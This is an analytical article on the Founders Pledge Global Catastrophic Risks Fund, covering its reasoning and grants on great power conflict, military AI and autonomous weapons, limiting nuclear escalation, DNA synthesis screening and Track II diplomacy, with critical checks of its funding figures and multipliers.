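# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund: its reasoning and its grants on AI, nuclear war and biological risk

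## Founders Pledge and the launch of the fund, 2021 to 2022

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund pools charitable donations to pay for work on war between great powers, nuclear war, dangerous artificial intelligence and biological catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, or do comparable damage to civilization. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, opened the fund in 2022, and Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, became the fund's manager.

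Members of Founders Pledge commit to donating part of the proceeds when they sell their companies or shares. The organization researches where the money might do the most good, advises members and handles the payments. When it announced the fund, it had more than 1,700 members, who had pledged over $8 billion since 2015 and donated more than $800 million. According to its *2022 Impact Report*, the charities and funds it recommended had received $66 million, so most of the donations went elsewhere. Donors to a pooled fund give up the choice of which charities to support, but members otherwise choose for themselves. In 2022 they took up 60 percent of the advisers' recommendations.

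### How the fund works

Anyone can contribute to the fund, whether or not they are a Founders Pledge member, and the fund's managers decide how to spend the money. They review possible grants every quarter, or sooner when an opportunity is urgent. They look for projects themselves and ask charities not to send unsolicited applications. Their criteria include whether the work would happen without the grant, whether other funders have left a gap, and whether the project could do harm, for instance by spreading dangerous knowledge.

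None of the donations pay for salaries or offices. Founders Pledge covers those with money from its members and other supporters, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. One supporter was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, which had given the organization more than $8.7 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. That movement tries to find where a donation does the most good. Another group from the movement, Giving What We Can, takes donations for the fund but no longer recommends it. It now recommends only programs backed by evaluators that it has examined and chosen to rely on, according to its *Founders Pledge* page. This is not a finding against the fund, but it leaves donors without that outside check on the managers' judgement.

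Grants made under the fund's name are either direct or advised. Direct grants come from the fund's pooled money. For advised grants, the fund's managers find and evaluate the project, but outside donors pay for it. Founders Pledge lists advised grants separately because the money never passes through the fund. The two kinds are easy to confuse, and adding them together makes the fund seem to have had much more money than it did. For example, when Hannah Yang, who runs communications for the research team, described ten of the organization's largest grants, she used "we" for all of them, although many were advised.

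Before launching the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, Founders Pledge had opened a Global Health and Development Fund and a Climate Change Fund in 2020, which paid out $658,000 and $2.3 million respectively in 2022. The Patient Philanthropy Fund followed in 2021 with $1 million, and its managers hoped to reach $100 million within ten years. They invest donations, for centuries if necessary, until an unusually good chance to protect humanity's future appears. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund would instead spend what it received. Founders Pledge presented the two as complements, recommending the new fund to donors who think the coming years are unusually dangerous and the Patient Philanthropy Fund to those who expect better opportunities later.

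### Rivalry between great powers as a risk factor

Stephen Clare's 2021 *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge is the source of the idea that set the fund apart from other funders of work on catastrophes. Clare treats hostility among great powers as a risk factor, a condition that makes several catastrophes more likely without being one itself. Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. Clare counts the United States, China and Russia, and probably India later in the century. Tse's *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (2018) had already compared this hostility to tobacco, which causes harm through many different diseases.

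Clare first estimates the chance of war, using three models. The simplest projects forward the modern rate of roughly two major wars per century. The second assumes that a war of some size breaks out about every two years and that its deaths per head of population follow a Pareto distribution, in which most wars are small but a few are thousands of times deadlier than the average. The third assumes that the danger fell considerably after 1945. Clare weighted the models by how plausible he found each, and arrived at about a one-in-three chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger in the next hundred years.

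The one-in-three estimate depends heavily on the weight given to each model. If major wars occur at random, twice a century on average, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent. On the Pareto model there would be about fifty wars in that time, and if each had a 1 percent chance of growing into a world war, the chance of at least one world war would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, about 39 percent. If each had a half percent chance, the result would be 22 percent. There have been too few world wars to show which model is right, so the estimate is a judgement about which to trust. Clare (2023), in *Great power conflict*, later gave 45 percent for this century, apparently for great power conflict in general.

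The next step runs from rivalry to catastrophe, and Clare traces five routes:

- Rival states fail to cooperate against a danger that they could have averted together.
- Fear of falling behind drives them to develop risky technology, and it causes a disaster.
- They fight a nuclear war.
- A totalitarian state comes out on top and makes its rule permanent.
- A war leaves civilization too weak to survive some later disaster, such as a pandemic.

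Failed cooperation and disasters with new technologies, such as advanced AI, can happen without a war, which is why Clare cared about tension as well as fighting. He gave a subjective probability to each step along each route, and by his estimates most of the danger came from these two routes. He compared his totals with the few other estimates that existed, but this is a weak test because those were largely guesses too.

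Clare steered donors toward research and diplomacy on emerging technologies because he judged that nuclear issues had more philanthropic money. The fund would soon have reason to revisit that judgement. Clare also favoured Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states, because it attracted little money, could continue when official channels had closed, and seemed less likely to backfire than most attempts to influence powerful governments.

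Donors may not be able to influence any of this. Governments already employ thousands of diplomats to manage these relationships, and a $100,000 grant looks absurdly small by comparison. The usual reply appeals to expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant lowered the chance of a war by one in a million, and the war would kill 65 million people, the middle of Tse's range for the Second World War. The grant would save 65 lives in expectation, at about $15,000 each. But nobody could ever observe a one-in-a-million change in either direction. Clare still listed tractability among the open questions in 2023.

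Founders Pledge's later reply, in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, grants that geopolitics is hard to shift but holds that progress on specific issues seems possible. This is more believable, but rivalry had looked like a good target because reducing it would reduce many dangers at once. A rule about drones or a working telephone line reduces only one or two, so donors who fall back on specific issues have to show that each is worth the money by itself.

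### Military AI and the remedies for it

Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's think tank on global affairs, where he had managed research on technology and world order. He took up one of the issues in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. His subject included "killer robots", early-warning systems that detect incoming attacks, and software that advises commanders. He was concerned with how these might start or widen a war between nuclear powers.

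He describes several ways in which they could. If machines on both sides react within seconds, a clash between patrols can become a battle before any political leader has heard of it, and a commander who pauses to think may lose. People also tend to defer to a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. An officer who sees a false warning of a missile attack may believe it because the system has usually been right, so a rule that a human must approve every launch protects less than it seems to. Complexity can also cause accidents. Two rival fleets of autonomous craft, each tested only against its own side's expectations, may interact in ways that neither navy foresaw, and the side that loses a ship cannot easily tell whether the cause was a malfunction or an order. Lastly, military competition may push states to field systems before they are safe, and Ruhl feared that this habit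 would carry over to the development of much more capable AI.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives and psychology, since there has been no war between great powers in which to observe such systems. Most of the list also appears in later scholarship. Horowitz (2026) names miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of warfare among the threats to nuclear stability, but thinks experience with AI may weaken automation bias over time. He also thinks AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government sure that its weapons would survive can wait out an alarm.

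In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), its head of research, Matt Lerner, compared some of the report's forecasts with events. Ruhl had cited a forecast on the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and none occurred by then. He had also cited an estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400, while Lerner puts the figure for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000. The weapons have developed roughly as expected, but the death toll in Ukraine does not show whether they make war between great powers more likely.

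In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) advised donors to focus on the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, perhaps beginning with talks between two of them, and to fund confidence-building measures. These are modest arrangements, such as notifications, hotlines and rules of conduct, that rivals use to lower the chance of a war neither wants. He advised against prioritizing a treaty to ban the weapons, which was the goal of the best-known campaign. The largest organizations already worked on the humanitarian side, few researchers studied the strategic side, and he did not expect a formal ban to be achievable.

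He has been largely right about the treaty so far. OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records that the countries reached consensus that year, after more than a decade of negotiation in Geneva, but only on a non-binding framework. But the obstacles to a treaty also hinder smaller measures. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites a 2025 American security strategy that promises dominance in such weapons, and a government with that aim has little interest in either a treaty or smaller restraints.

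Ruhl's favourite example of a confidence-building measure was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Its precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, had cited the 1972 agreement as evidence that enemies can cooperate to avoid miscalculation (CNAS 2021). A version for autonomous craft would have to settle what each side tells the other about its deployments, whether a craft should signal how autonomous it is, and whether some waters should be closed to such craft. A state might also declare a "shoot second" posture, under which its armed systems return fire but never fire first.

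The fund spent its early money on finding out whether this was feasible. In 2023 it made a direct grant of $100,000 to CNAS, and its managers advised a German fund, Effektiv Spenden's Zukunft Bewahren, to give another $100,000 for a workshop. Ruhl attended and described the results in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The CNAS team looked five to fifteen years ahead, at American and Chinese forces in the air and at sea. They decided to cover all uncrewed craft, because an autonomous drone differs from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which inspectors cannot check from a distance. They also found that understandings the United States and China reached in 2014 define a "military vessel" by reference to other agreements, and that the definition seems to leave out ships without crews.

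Participants then played through a crisis set in the Spratly Islands in 2030, with different measures in place beforehand, to see which might help. At the end, one participant remarked that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it, and Ruhl agreed. If so, the topic was neglected, but governments might still not adopt the proposals, and Ruhl acknowledged that they would make a difference only once somebody put them into practice.

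### The launch

The two studies supplied most of the announcement of 2022. Founders Pledge listed five areas for the fund:

- war between great powers, such as a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan;
- nuclear war, especially new threats to stability such as weaknesses in the systems that command nuclear forces;
- AI, from autonomous weapons to systems that could transform society;
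- biological catastrophe, whether from natural pandemics, engineered pathogens, laboratory accidents or misuse of synthetic biology;
- emerging threats from new technologies and in new domains.

The managers also planned to train and support researchers in the field and to pay for better methods of studying rare disasters, including forecasting and experimental wargames. They called international security their "current specialty" and expected to broaden their focus as the staff grew. They argued that a pooled fund could start new organizations, promise money for several years, join other funders in grants too large for one donor, and act quickly when a political opportunity was likely to be brief.

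The announcement addressed two kinds of donor. Longtermists, who hold that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now, think the worst feature of a catastrophe is that it might end or permanently stunt human history. Other donors want to prevent the deaths of millions of people alive today. Founders Pledge told both that they could support the same fund, because some of the work would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and the two aims often converge in practice. Its example was the incidents agreement, which might prevent an accidental clash within a few years and might also give states a starting point for governing far more powerful AI. The managers admitted that some grants would lean toward one group's concerns, and donors could not choose which.

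### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

In 2022 Founders Pledge also provided $1.86 million to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies the dangers of new military technology. The political scientist Andrew Reddie leads it, and Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, is one of its faculty directors. The lab's plans closely followed Ruhl's report and covered AI in nuclear command systems, other threats to strategic stability, and confidence-building measures.

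Founders Pledge explained its reasons for the grant on its *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* page. Few organizations outside government worked on these risks. Researchers affiliated with the lab had advised the State Department on AI in nuclear command and had worked with the United Nations' disarmament institute on confidence-building measures. Founders Pledge hoped the lab's students would take jobs in government, the national laboratories and technology companies. It also valued the lab's freedom to criticize the US government, and cited Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, in which he accused policymakers of exaggerating an arms race. Ruhl joined the lab's external advisory board to help keep it to its mission. This gave the funder a close view of the work but made him a less independent judge of the results.

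The $1.86 million that founded the lab was almost certainly an advised grant. Founders Pledge's report for 2022 lists the lab among the recommended charities that its members had supported, and introduces the new fund separately, without listing any grants. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page gives 2023 as the year in which the fund would begin to allocate donations. The totals that Founders Pledge published for 2025 imply that the fund had paid out about $1.9 million by the end of 2024. If that included the Berkeley money, only about $37,000 would remain for all other direct grants in those years, but the CNAS grant alone was $100,000, so the fund cannot have paid the $1.86 million. The fund did give the lab some money, though, since the lab's support "includes targeted grants from the GCR Fund", according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees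 Funded by Our Community*.

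## The nuclear funding gap and the case for limiting a nuclear war, 2023 to 2025

When Clare steered donors toward emerging technologies in 2021, he assumed that nuclear issues had more philanthropic money. That same year, the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, announced it would leave the field. It gave roughly $30 million more over three years and closed the program in 2024, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

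### How much money the field lost

Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, put MacArthur's nuclear grants at about $15 million a year, out of about $47 million from all private philanthropy. On those figures, losing MacArthur's grants meant losing 32 percent of the field's philanthropic funding. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the same two figures but expected the total to fall by only about $5 million a year, to $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer grantmaker, planned to give about $10 million a year.

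MacArthur reportedly estimated its share at about 45 percent, but it counted only philanthropic money for civil society groups, most of them American. If $15 million was 45 percent, MacArthur's total was about $33 million. Presumably the other $14 million in Toma's count went to recipients outside MacArthur's definition, or the two estimates cover different years.

Toma's figure of $5 million soon looked optimistic, because late in 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a foundation that had made one of its largest grants partly to support nuclear grantmaking. But Ruhl's figure of 32 percent leaves out Longview's money, so the real loss was probably between the two figures. Some of the gap closed later. Nearly half of the ten core organizations that MacArthur supported to the end found some replacement funding, and in April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025)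 announced a consortium of funders, including Founders Pledge, with up to $10.2 million.

Some experts suspected that MacArthur had left the field because its grants achieved too little. In its last years there, the foundation had made a "big bet" on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear bombs, and the evaluators it hired saw no clear path from the work to its goals. Ruhl replied that the evaluators had judged only this bet and had warned against applying their findings to the rest of the field. As he understood it, MacArthur withdrew because of internal politics and shifting priorities. Ruhl's account is plausible, since a new president had taken over at about the time the head of the nuclear program left, but MacArthur never fully explained the decision.

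Ruhl also saw an opportunity, because organizations short of money might be willing to rethink their priorities, and a new donor could draw them away from nonproliferation and toward preventing the largest wars. Toma agreed that it was an unusually good time to reshape the field, but urged funders to support varied approaches, including some they disagreed with. Under Ruhl's plan, an organization that needs money may adopt a donor's priorities without believing in them, and Toma's advice guards against this.

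### The argument for working right of boom

Earlier in 2023, Ruhl had set out the priorities he wanted in Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*. "Boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon. Work left of boom tries to prevent it through means such as deterrence, arms control or disarmament, while work right of boom tries to limit the harm afterwards. Right-of-boom work includes plans for stopping a war after the first few strikes, hotlines that would still function by then, civil defence, and ways to produce food if smoke dims the sun.

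Ruhl was looking for an impact multiplier in nuclear philanthropy, a feature that makes a dollar do more good in one funding opportunity than in another. In global health, one such feature is the poverty of the people helped, because a dollar is worth far more to someone who has almost nothing. He hoped to find one that would narrow the choices for nuclear funders as sharply.

He starts with how many people a nuclear war could kill. Suppose that a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war a billion. Other things equal, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much. Even if the attack were 100 times as likely as the war, the war would still matter 100 times as much. The harm may also grow faster than the number of weapons used, because soot from burning cities could cool the planet and ruin harvests. Scientists dispute how severe this "nuclear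 winter" would be.

Donors who accept this still do not know what to fund, because nobody can reliably rank the projects. Ruhl's guide combines several forecasts to put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, but it also cites an estimate of 0.1 to 10 percent. Experts disagree about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make the world safer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

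Ruhl's response is "robust diversification", an idea he took from Founders Pledge's climate research. Donors combine approaches that are unlikely to fail together, and give special weight to those that would still help if events went badly. Deterrence and escalation control make a good pair because escalation control matters only once deterrence has failed. In an interview posted on the EA Forum, Ruhl called right-of-boom work the "seatbelts and airbags of the nuclear world". When donors cannot tell which approach works best, he thinks they should favour the neglected ones, because other funders are less likely to have already funded the best projects.

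To find out how neglected this work was, he searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of philanthropic grants, and read their descriptions. He added grants he found elsewhere and counted doubtful cases as right of boom to avoid exaggerating the neglect. Even so, right-of-boom work received at most one thirtieth of the money. His list of grants adds up as follows.

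| Subject of the grants | Total, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Climate and other effects of nuclear war | 7.98 |
| Food after a global catastrophe | 4.47 |
| Escalation and nuclear command systems | 1.00 |
| Unclear cases | 3.26 |
| All | 16.71 |

One unclear $500,000 grant to Berkeley seems to appear twice. Philanthropists spent roughly $530 million on nuclear issues from 2012 to 2022, of which about $1 million went to work on keeping a limited nuclear war from escalating, the subject that interested Ruhl most. Most of the other right-of-boom money went to studies of nuclear winter and research on emergency food. Open Philanthropy and a related foundation provided much of this funding.

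Ruhl regarded one thirtieth as an upper bound. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thought the true share was smaller. But a count based on grant descriptions could also be too low, because a general grant to a think tank may pay for a scholar of escalation without the description mentioning it. Ruhl acknowledged that he might have missed or mislabelled some grants.

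### What a thirtyfold gap proves

Founders Pledge presented the ratio as a possible thirtyfold multiplier, "and likely much higher", all else being equal. Converting a funding gap into a multiplier requires an assumption about how returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money does the same amount of good. If the good done by spending S is *a* × ln S, the next dollar does *a*/S, and a dollar in a field with a thirtieth of the money does thirty times as much. But this holds only if *a*, the importance and tractability of the work, is the same in both fields. If work right of boom is ten times harder to turn into results, the multiplier drops to three, and if it is thirty times harder, the advantage disappears.

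Ruhl correctly observes that almost all the harm of nuclear war lies right of boom, but preventing the first use would prevent all of that harm too, so importance favours right-of-boom work less than the argument suggests. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a first use, *q* the chance that an all-out war follows, and *D* the deaths in such a war. The expected deaths from all-out war are then p × q × D. If *p* is 1 percent, *q* is 20 percent and *D* is a billion, the result is two million a year. Halving either *p* or *q* would save a million, but halving *p* would also prevent half of the smaller wars. The case for working on *q* therefore depends on *q* being cheaper to reduce than *p*, and the funding gap is the main evidence that it is.

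The thirtyfold gap also includes only philanthropic money. Parts of the US government plan for what happens after deterrence fails, above all Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear war. Ruhl could not find out how much they spend, and much of the spending is probably classified. If it is large, the subject is less neglected than the gap implies. He and Acton argue that official interest helps, because outsiders can more easily influence a government that is already thinking about an issue. They also expect military planners to think mainly about winning and to pay less attention to how an enemy might interpret each move. This is a fair case for outside research, but it now depends on researchers being able to influence officials rather than on the funding gap.

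Ruhl accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other donors have stayed away for bad reasons, and he considers several. Some funders think the existence of nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, so they want disarmament. The subject is also politically awkward. According to Acton, people on the left avoid admitting that anyone could control a nuclear war, because that might justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Scholars may not propose such projects because they assume nobody will pay for them, and funders who receive no proposals conclude that there is nothing to support. None of these reasons bears on whether the work would succeed, though two others do.

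### Whether planning would work, and whether it could backfire

Donors may be unable to affect how a nuclear war unfolds. Ruhl has written that nobody knows whether they can, and that limiting a war might even prove easier than preventing one. A reader pointed out that the money would be wasted if donors could not change whether a war escalates, even if escalation was not certain, and that they may have less influence once a war begins and a few leaders make all the decisions. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem. He still expected such a neglected subject to offer some easy gains, and suggested studying how to contain a war after North Korea uses a nuclear weapon, how China views communication during a war, and how escalation works among three nuclear powers.

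The third suggestion reflects China's nuclear buildup. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China could have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, and most Cold War theories of deterrence assumed only two main rivals. Chinese experts have also tended to believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had started. If Chinese leaders shared that view, an American effort to keep a war small could fail.

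The best later evidence comes from three workshops that the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024, on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six specialists and skilled forecasters considered four imaginary crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates differed enormously, but participants in all three workshops generally expected the first nuclear use to be a test or a demonstration, and doubted that the United States would respond with a nuclear weapon of its own. If they are right, there may be time to prevent further escalation. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that easing the pressure to escalate after first use was neglected and could matter a great deal. These are experts' judgements about invented crises, and they are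 better evidence that success would be valuable than that a donor could bring it about.

The other worry, which Ruhl takes seriously, is that planning to limit a nuclear war makes one more likely, because leaders may come to think that they could win or survive it. He answers that wars can also begin by accident, whatever leaders believe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, by the usual account, a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped his submarine's captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. Ruhl also argues that civil defence might make an attacker less sure of succeeding. He adds in the guide that even disarmament could backfire, since states that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones.

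Even a small increase in leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, suppose that research lowers the chance of all-out war after a first use from 20 to 16 percent, but makes leaders slightly bolder and raises the yearly chance of a first use from 1 to 1.25 percent. The expected deaths from all-out war stay the same, and there are more small wars. Ruhl proposes to fund research on whether this would happen. That is reasonable, but a critic who thinks the study of limited war is itself harmful would object that the proposal assumes such study is acceptable.

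Another reader of the Founders Pledge argument disputed the claim of neglect, arguing that governments would spend enormous sums after a nuclear war began. If each year carried a 0.1 percent chance of a war that prompted $1 trillion in spending, the expected amount would be $1 billion a year. That is about sixty times what philanthropists spent right of boom from 2012 to 2022, and twice what they spent on prevention. The reader later allowed that a dollar spent before a war might be worth thirty spent after it. This reduces the $1 billion to about $33 million a year, roughly equal to what the reader took to be current spending on prevention.

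Ruhl replied that many nuclear wars would be over before anyone could spend the money. Hotlines and changes to targeting policy have to be in place beforehand, new food technologies take years to develop, and a war might destroy both the donors' fortunes and the banks that would transfer them. Less than $10 million can influence a whole field before a war but would hardly matter after one. A colleague thought a dollar spent beforehand might be worth thousands spent afterwards, or might buy something that no later sum could. At a thousand to one, the reader's billion is equivalent to $1 million a year spent beforehand. The reply is convincing for escalation control, since nobody can install a hotline during a nuclear exchange. It is weaker for food and relief, where governments would have months or years to spend money. Food projects received about a quarter of the money Ruhl counted.

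### Fifty government dollars for one

The July 2023 guide adds a second multiplier, leverage over government budgets. Its example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American program that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. As the Soviet Union collapsed, MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation paid for a report by the Harvard professor Ash Carter on what might happen to its arsenal. Carter also helped draft a bill that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering, and Congress passed it in 1991. By 2005 the government had spent more than $5 billion on the program, which eventually eliminated over 7,500 warheads.

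Ruhl estimates that the foundations spent $5 million to $10 million. He takes the higher figure, gives them 10 percent of the credit and calculates:

0.10 × $5 billion ÷ $10 million = 50

Each philanthropic dollar thus moved fifty government dollars, and each million paid for the destruction of about 75 warheads.

Ruhl makes clear that the 10 percent is a guess, and the multiplier changes in proportion to it, falling to five at 1 percent and to one at 0.2 percent. The senators were already at work, so the foundations may mainly have sped up and improved the law. That could still have been very valuable while the weapons were poorly guarded, but it is hard to convert into a share of fourteen years of spending.

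The choice of example matters more, because Ruhl picked one of the most celebrated successes in the history of nuclear philanthropy. The multiplier of fifty therefore describes only what a success might look like, while a donor deciding on a new grant needs to know the average result. If one such project in ten does as well and the others achieve nothing, the average multiplier is five, and if only one in fifty does, it is one. MacArthur, which shared the credit for Cooperative Threat Reduction, also made the disappointing bet on nuclear materials. Advocacy may be a good use of money even if many projects fail.

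This multiplier can also be combined with the thirtyfold one, to give 1,500, only if the two are independent. Nunn and Lugar already wanted to act on Soviet weapons, but legislators may avoid some of the subjects that donors avoid as politically awkward, and there the leverage would be smaller. Ruhl did not multiply the two figures, and he was open to doubt about his conclusions in general. He suggested that donors who cared about the field but disagreed with him might support large general organizations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

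### The grants to Carnegie and to Lewis and Schake

In 2023 Founders Pledge committed $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for a three-year project called "Averting Armageddon", and it listed the project in January 2024. The project aimed to develop and promote ways to keep a limited nuclear war from growing, and Yang describes it as modelled on the findings of Ruhl's guide. Outside donors paid for it because it was an advised grant.

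It is difficult to trace what the money produced. The 2024 workshops fit the project's purpose closely, but another donor helped pay for what appear to be the same events. Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment* records $52,000 from its Longtermism Fund, announced in August 2023, for a series of escalation workshops likely to start in January 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Policy* page lists five projects, including one on the future of arms control, but none called "Averting Armageddon". The work may have gone ahead under another name, but donors have no published list of results by which to judge the grant.

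The second grant, made directly in 2025, gave $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war, nearly a quarter of the fund's direct grants that year. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, led the one-year project. According to Founders Pledge, it covered communications during a nuclear war, the use of AI in negotiations, and "dead hand" systems, which are designed to retaliate even if an attack kills a country's leaders. A conservative partner suits a subject that, according to Acton, both political camps avoid.

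Ruhl's research led directly to this project, and the fund's managers developed the proposal with Lewis. Lewis and Acton had also reviewed the right-of-boom paper before it was published. Acton supported its claim that such work was neglected, and his program later received money on that basis. Lewis was more guarded, warning that the work had been "tainted by its popularity with a certain group of people", meaning Cold War strategists whose ideas seemed to drive the arms race, though he thought others could do it with integrity. In a field this small, a funder can hardly avoid consulting people it may later support, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no stake in the funding.

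Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says the grant supported a group of experts who explored how enemies might negotiate peace after nuclear weapons had struck civilians, but it names no resulting report, proposal or change in policy.

The two grants made the subject less neglected. They totaled $2.9 million, almost three times the funding Ruhl had found for escalation and command systems over the previous decade. If returns are logarithmic, raising the total from $1 million to $3.9 million makes the next dollar about a quarter as valuable, so a donor who wants to follow Ruhl's reasoning now would have to count the grants again.

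## Biosecurity and unofficial diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

*Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors that grew out of research in 2023, argues for concentrating on the worst pandemics, for reasons similar to those for concentrating on the worst nuclear wars. Deaths from outbreaks are very unevenly distributed, so one extreme pandemic can kill more people than many smaller ones combined. Governments and foundations spend billions of dollars on health security, but they disproportionately neglect the extreme cases.

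### Priorities in biosecurity

Founders Pledge advises donors to worry most about engineered pathogens, because new biotechnology may give reckless or malicious people capabilities they now lack. Nobody knows what such a pathogen would look like, so the best defences do not depend on predicting it. Examples include respirators, lamps that disinfect indoor air, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a germ that nobody was looking for.

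The guide generally puts prevention ahead of response, which looks like the reverse of Ruhl's nuclear advice. The problems differ because leaders can choose to stop a nuclear war after a few strikes, whereas a pathogen spreads whatever anyone decides. Founders Pledge is also very unsure that drugs and vaccines would work against the worst pathogens.

Biosecurity work can also backfire. Published research may show someone how to make a weapon, and a rival state may mistake a defensive program for an offensive one and start its own. Founders Pledge gives donors a checklist for spotting these dangers and favours projects that a rival could hardly misread. A rival is less likely to misread a stockpile of respirators than experiments on dangerous viruses.

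Neglect is harder to show in biosecurity than in work on nuclear escalation, where Ruhl had found about $1 million in funding over a decade. Philanthropists give tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year to prevent catastrophic pandemics, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page. That is probably more than they give to all nuclear work. A small fund can still find gaps, but it has to show that the large funders have missed them.

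### Screening synthetic DNA

The largest biosecurity grant began, as Yang recounts, with a 2023 proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also runs a biosecurity program. The Initiative brought Founders Pledge the idea of an independent organization to strengthen international norms for safe biological research. Outside donors gave $3 million in October 2023 on the fund managers' advice, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) opened publicly in February 2024.

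IBBIS started with DNA synthesis screening, in which commercial suppliers compare the custom DNA sequences that laboratories order with sequences known to be dangerous before filling the order. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, IBBIS has since launched the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source screening tool for suppliers anywhere in the world, and looks for weaknesses in existing screening.

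A free tool makes screening cheaper, but it does not force reluctant companies to screen. If one country imposes strict rules, a terrorist can order from a supplier in another, which is a good reason to give the task to an international body. For the same reason, the tool's launch is weak evidence of success. Better measures would be the share of the world's orders that suppliers screen and how often dangerous orders still get through.

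Founders Pledge had worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative before, and its account of the earlier grant shows how easily a small grant can be given too much credit. In 2021 Founders Pledge's Covid-19 fund gave the initiative's biosecurity program $15,000 to help plan a new international mechanism for pandemic preparedness. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* describes a World Bank fund announced in 2022 as the result. That fund distributed $300 million in its first round, or $20,000 for every dollar of the grant. But governments had just lived through Covid-19, and many would have wanted such a fund anyway.

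Founders Pledge also supported SecureBio, which researches early detection of unfamiliar pathogens and briefs policymakers on engineered pandemics. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* page, which draws on tax filings, lists $342,159 from Founders Pledge's American charity in 2024. Some of the support came from the fund, but the tax data do not separate the fund's money from members' money. The total was a small part of SecureBio's income, since Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists a $4 million award that November.

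In 2025 the fund gave $150,000 to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, for a government placement at the intersection of AI and biosecurity. The placement was meant to bring technical knowledge to officials who make decisions in a fast-moving field. This was the only one of the fund's ten grants that year devoted mainly to biology, and it made up about 9 percent of the money granted.

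### How unofficial talks might lower the risk

Mistrust between states can create biological dangers, as Ruhl illustrates in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. After the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet program and later defected, wrote that they took American defensive research as a sign of secret offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this, but officials who distrusted a treaty might also have distrusted visiting scientists.

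This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it feels unsafe, its rival takes this for aggression and arms too, and both end up less secure. Track II talks might interrupt the cycle by giving each government better information about the other. Even if nobody speaks frankly, participants can learn from whom the other side sends, who defers to whom, and whether a safety-minded scientist commands respect. Both sides usually expect the participants to brief their governments afterwards. A participant in US-China talks that the fund supported told reporters that someone was surely collecting intelligence at every meeting, and welcomed this as a quick way to get a message through.

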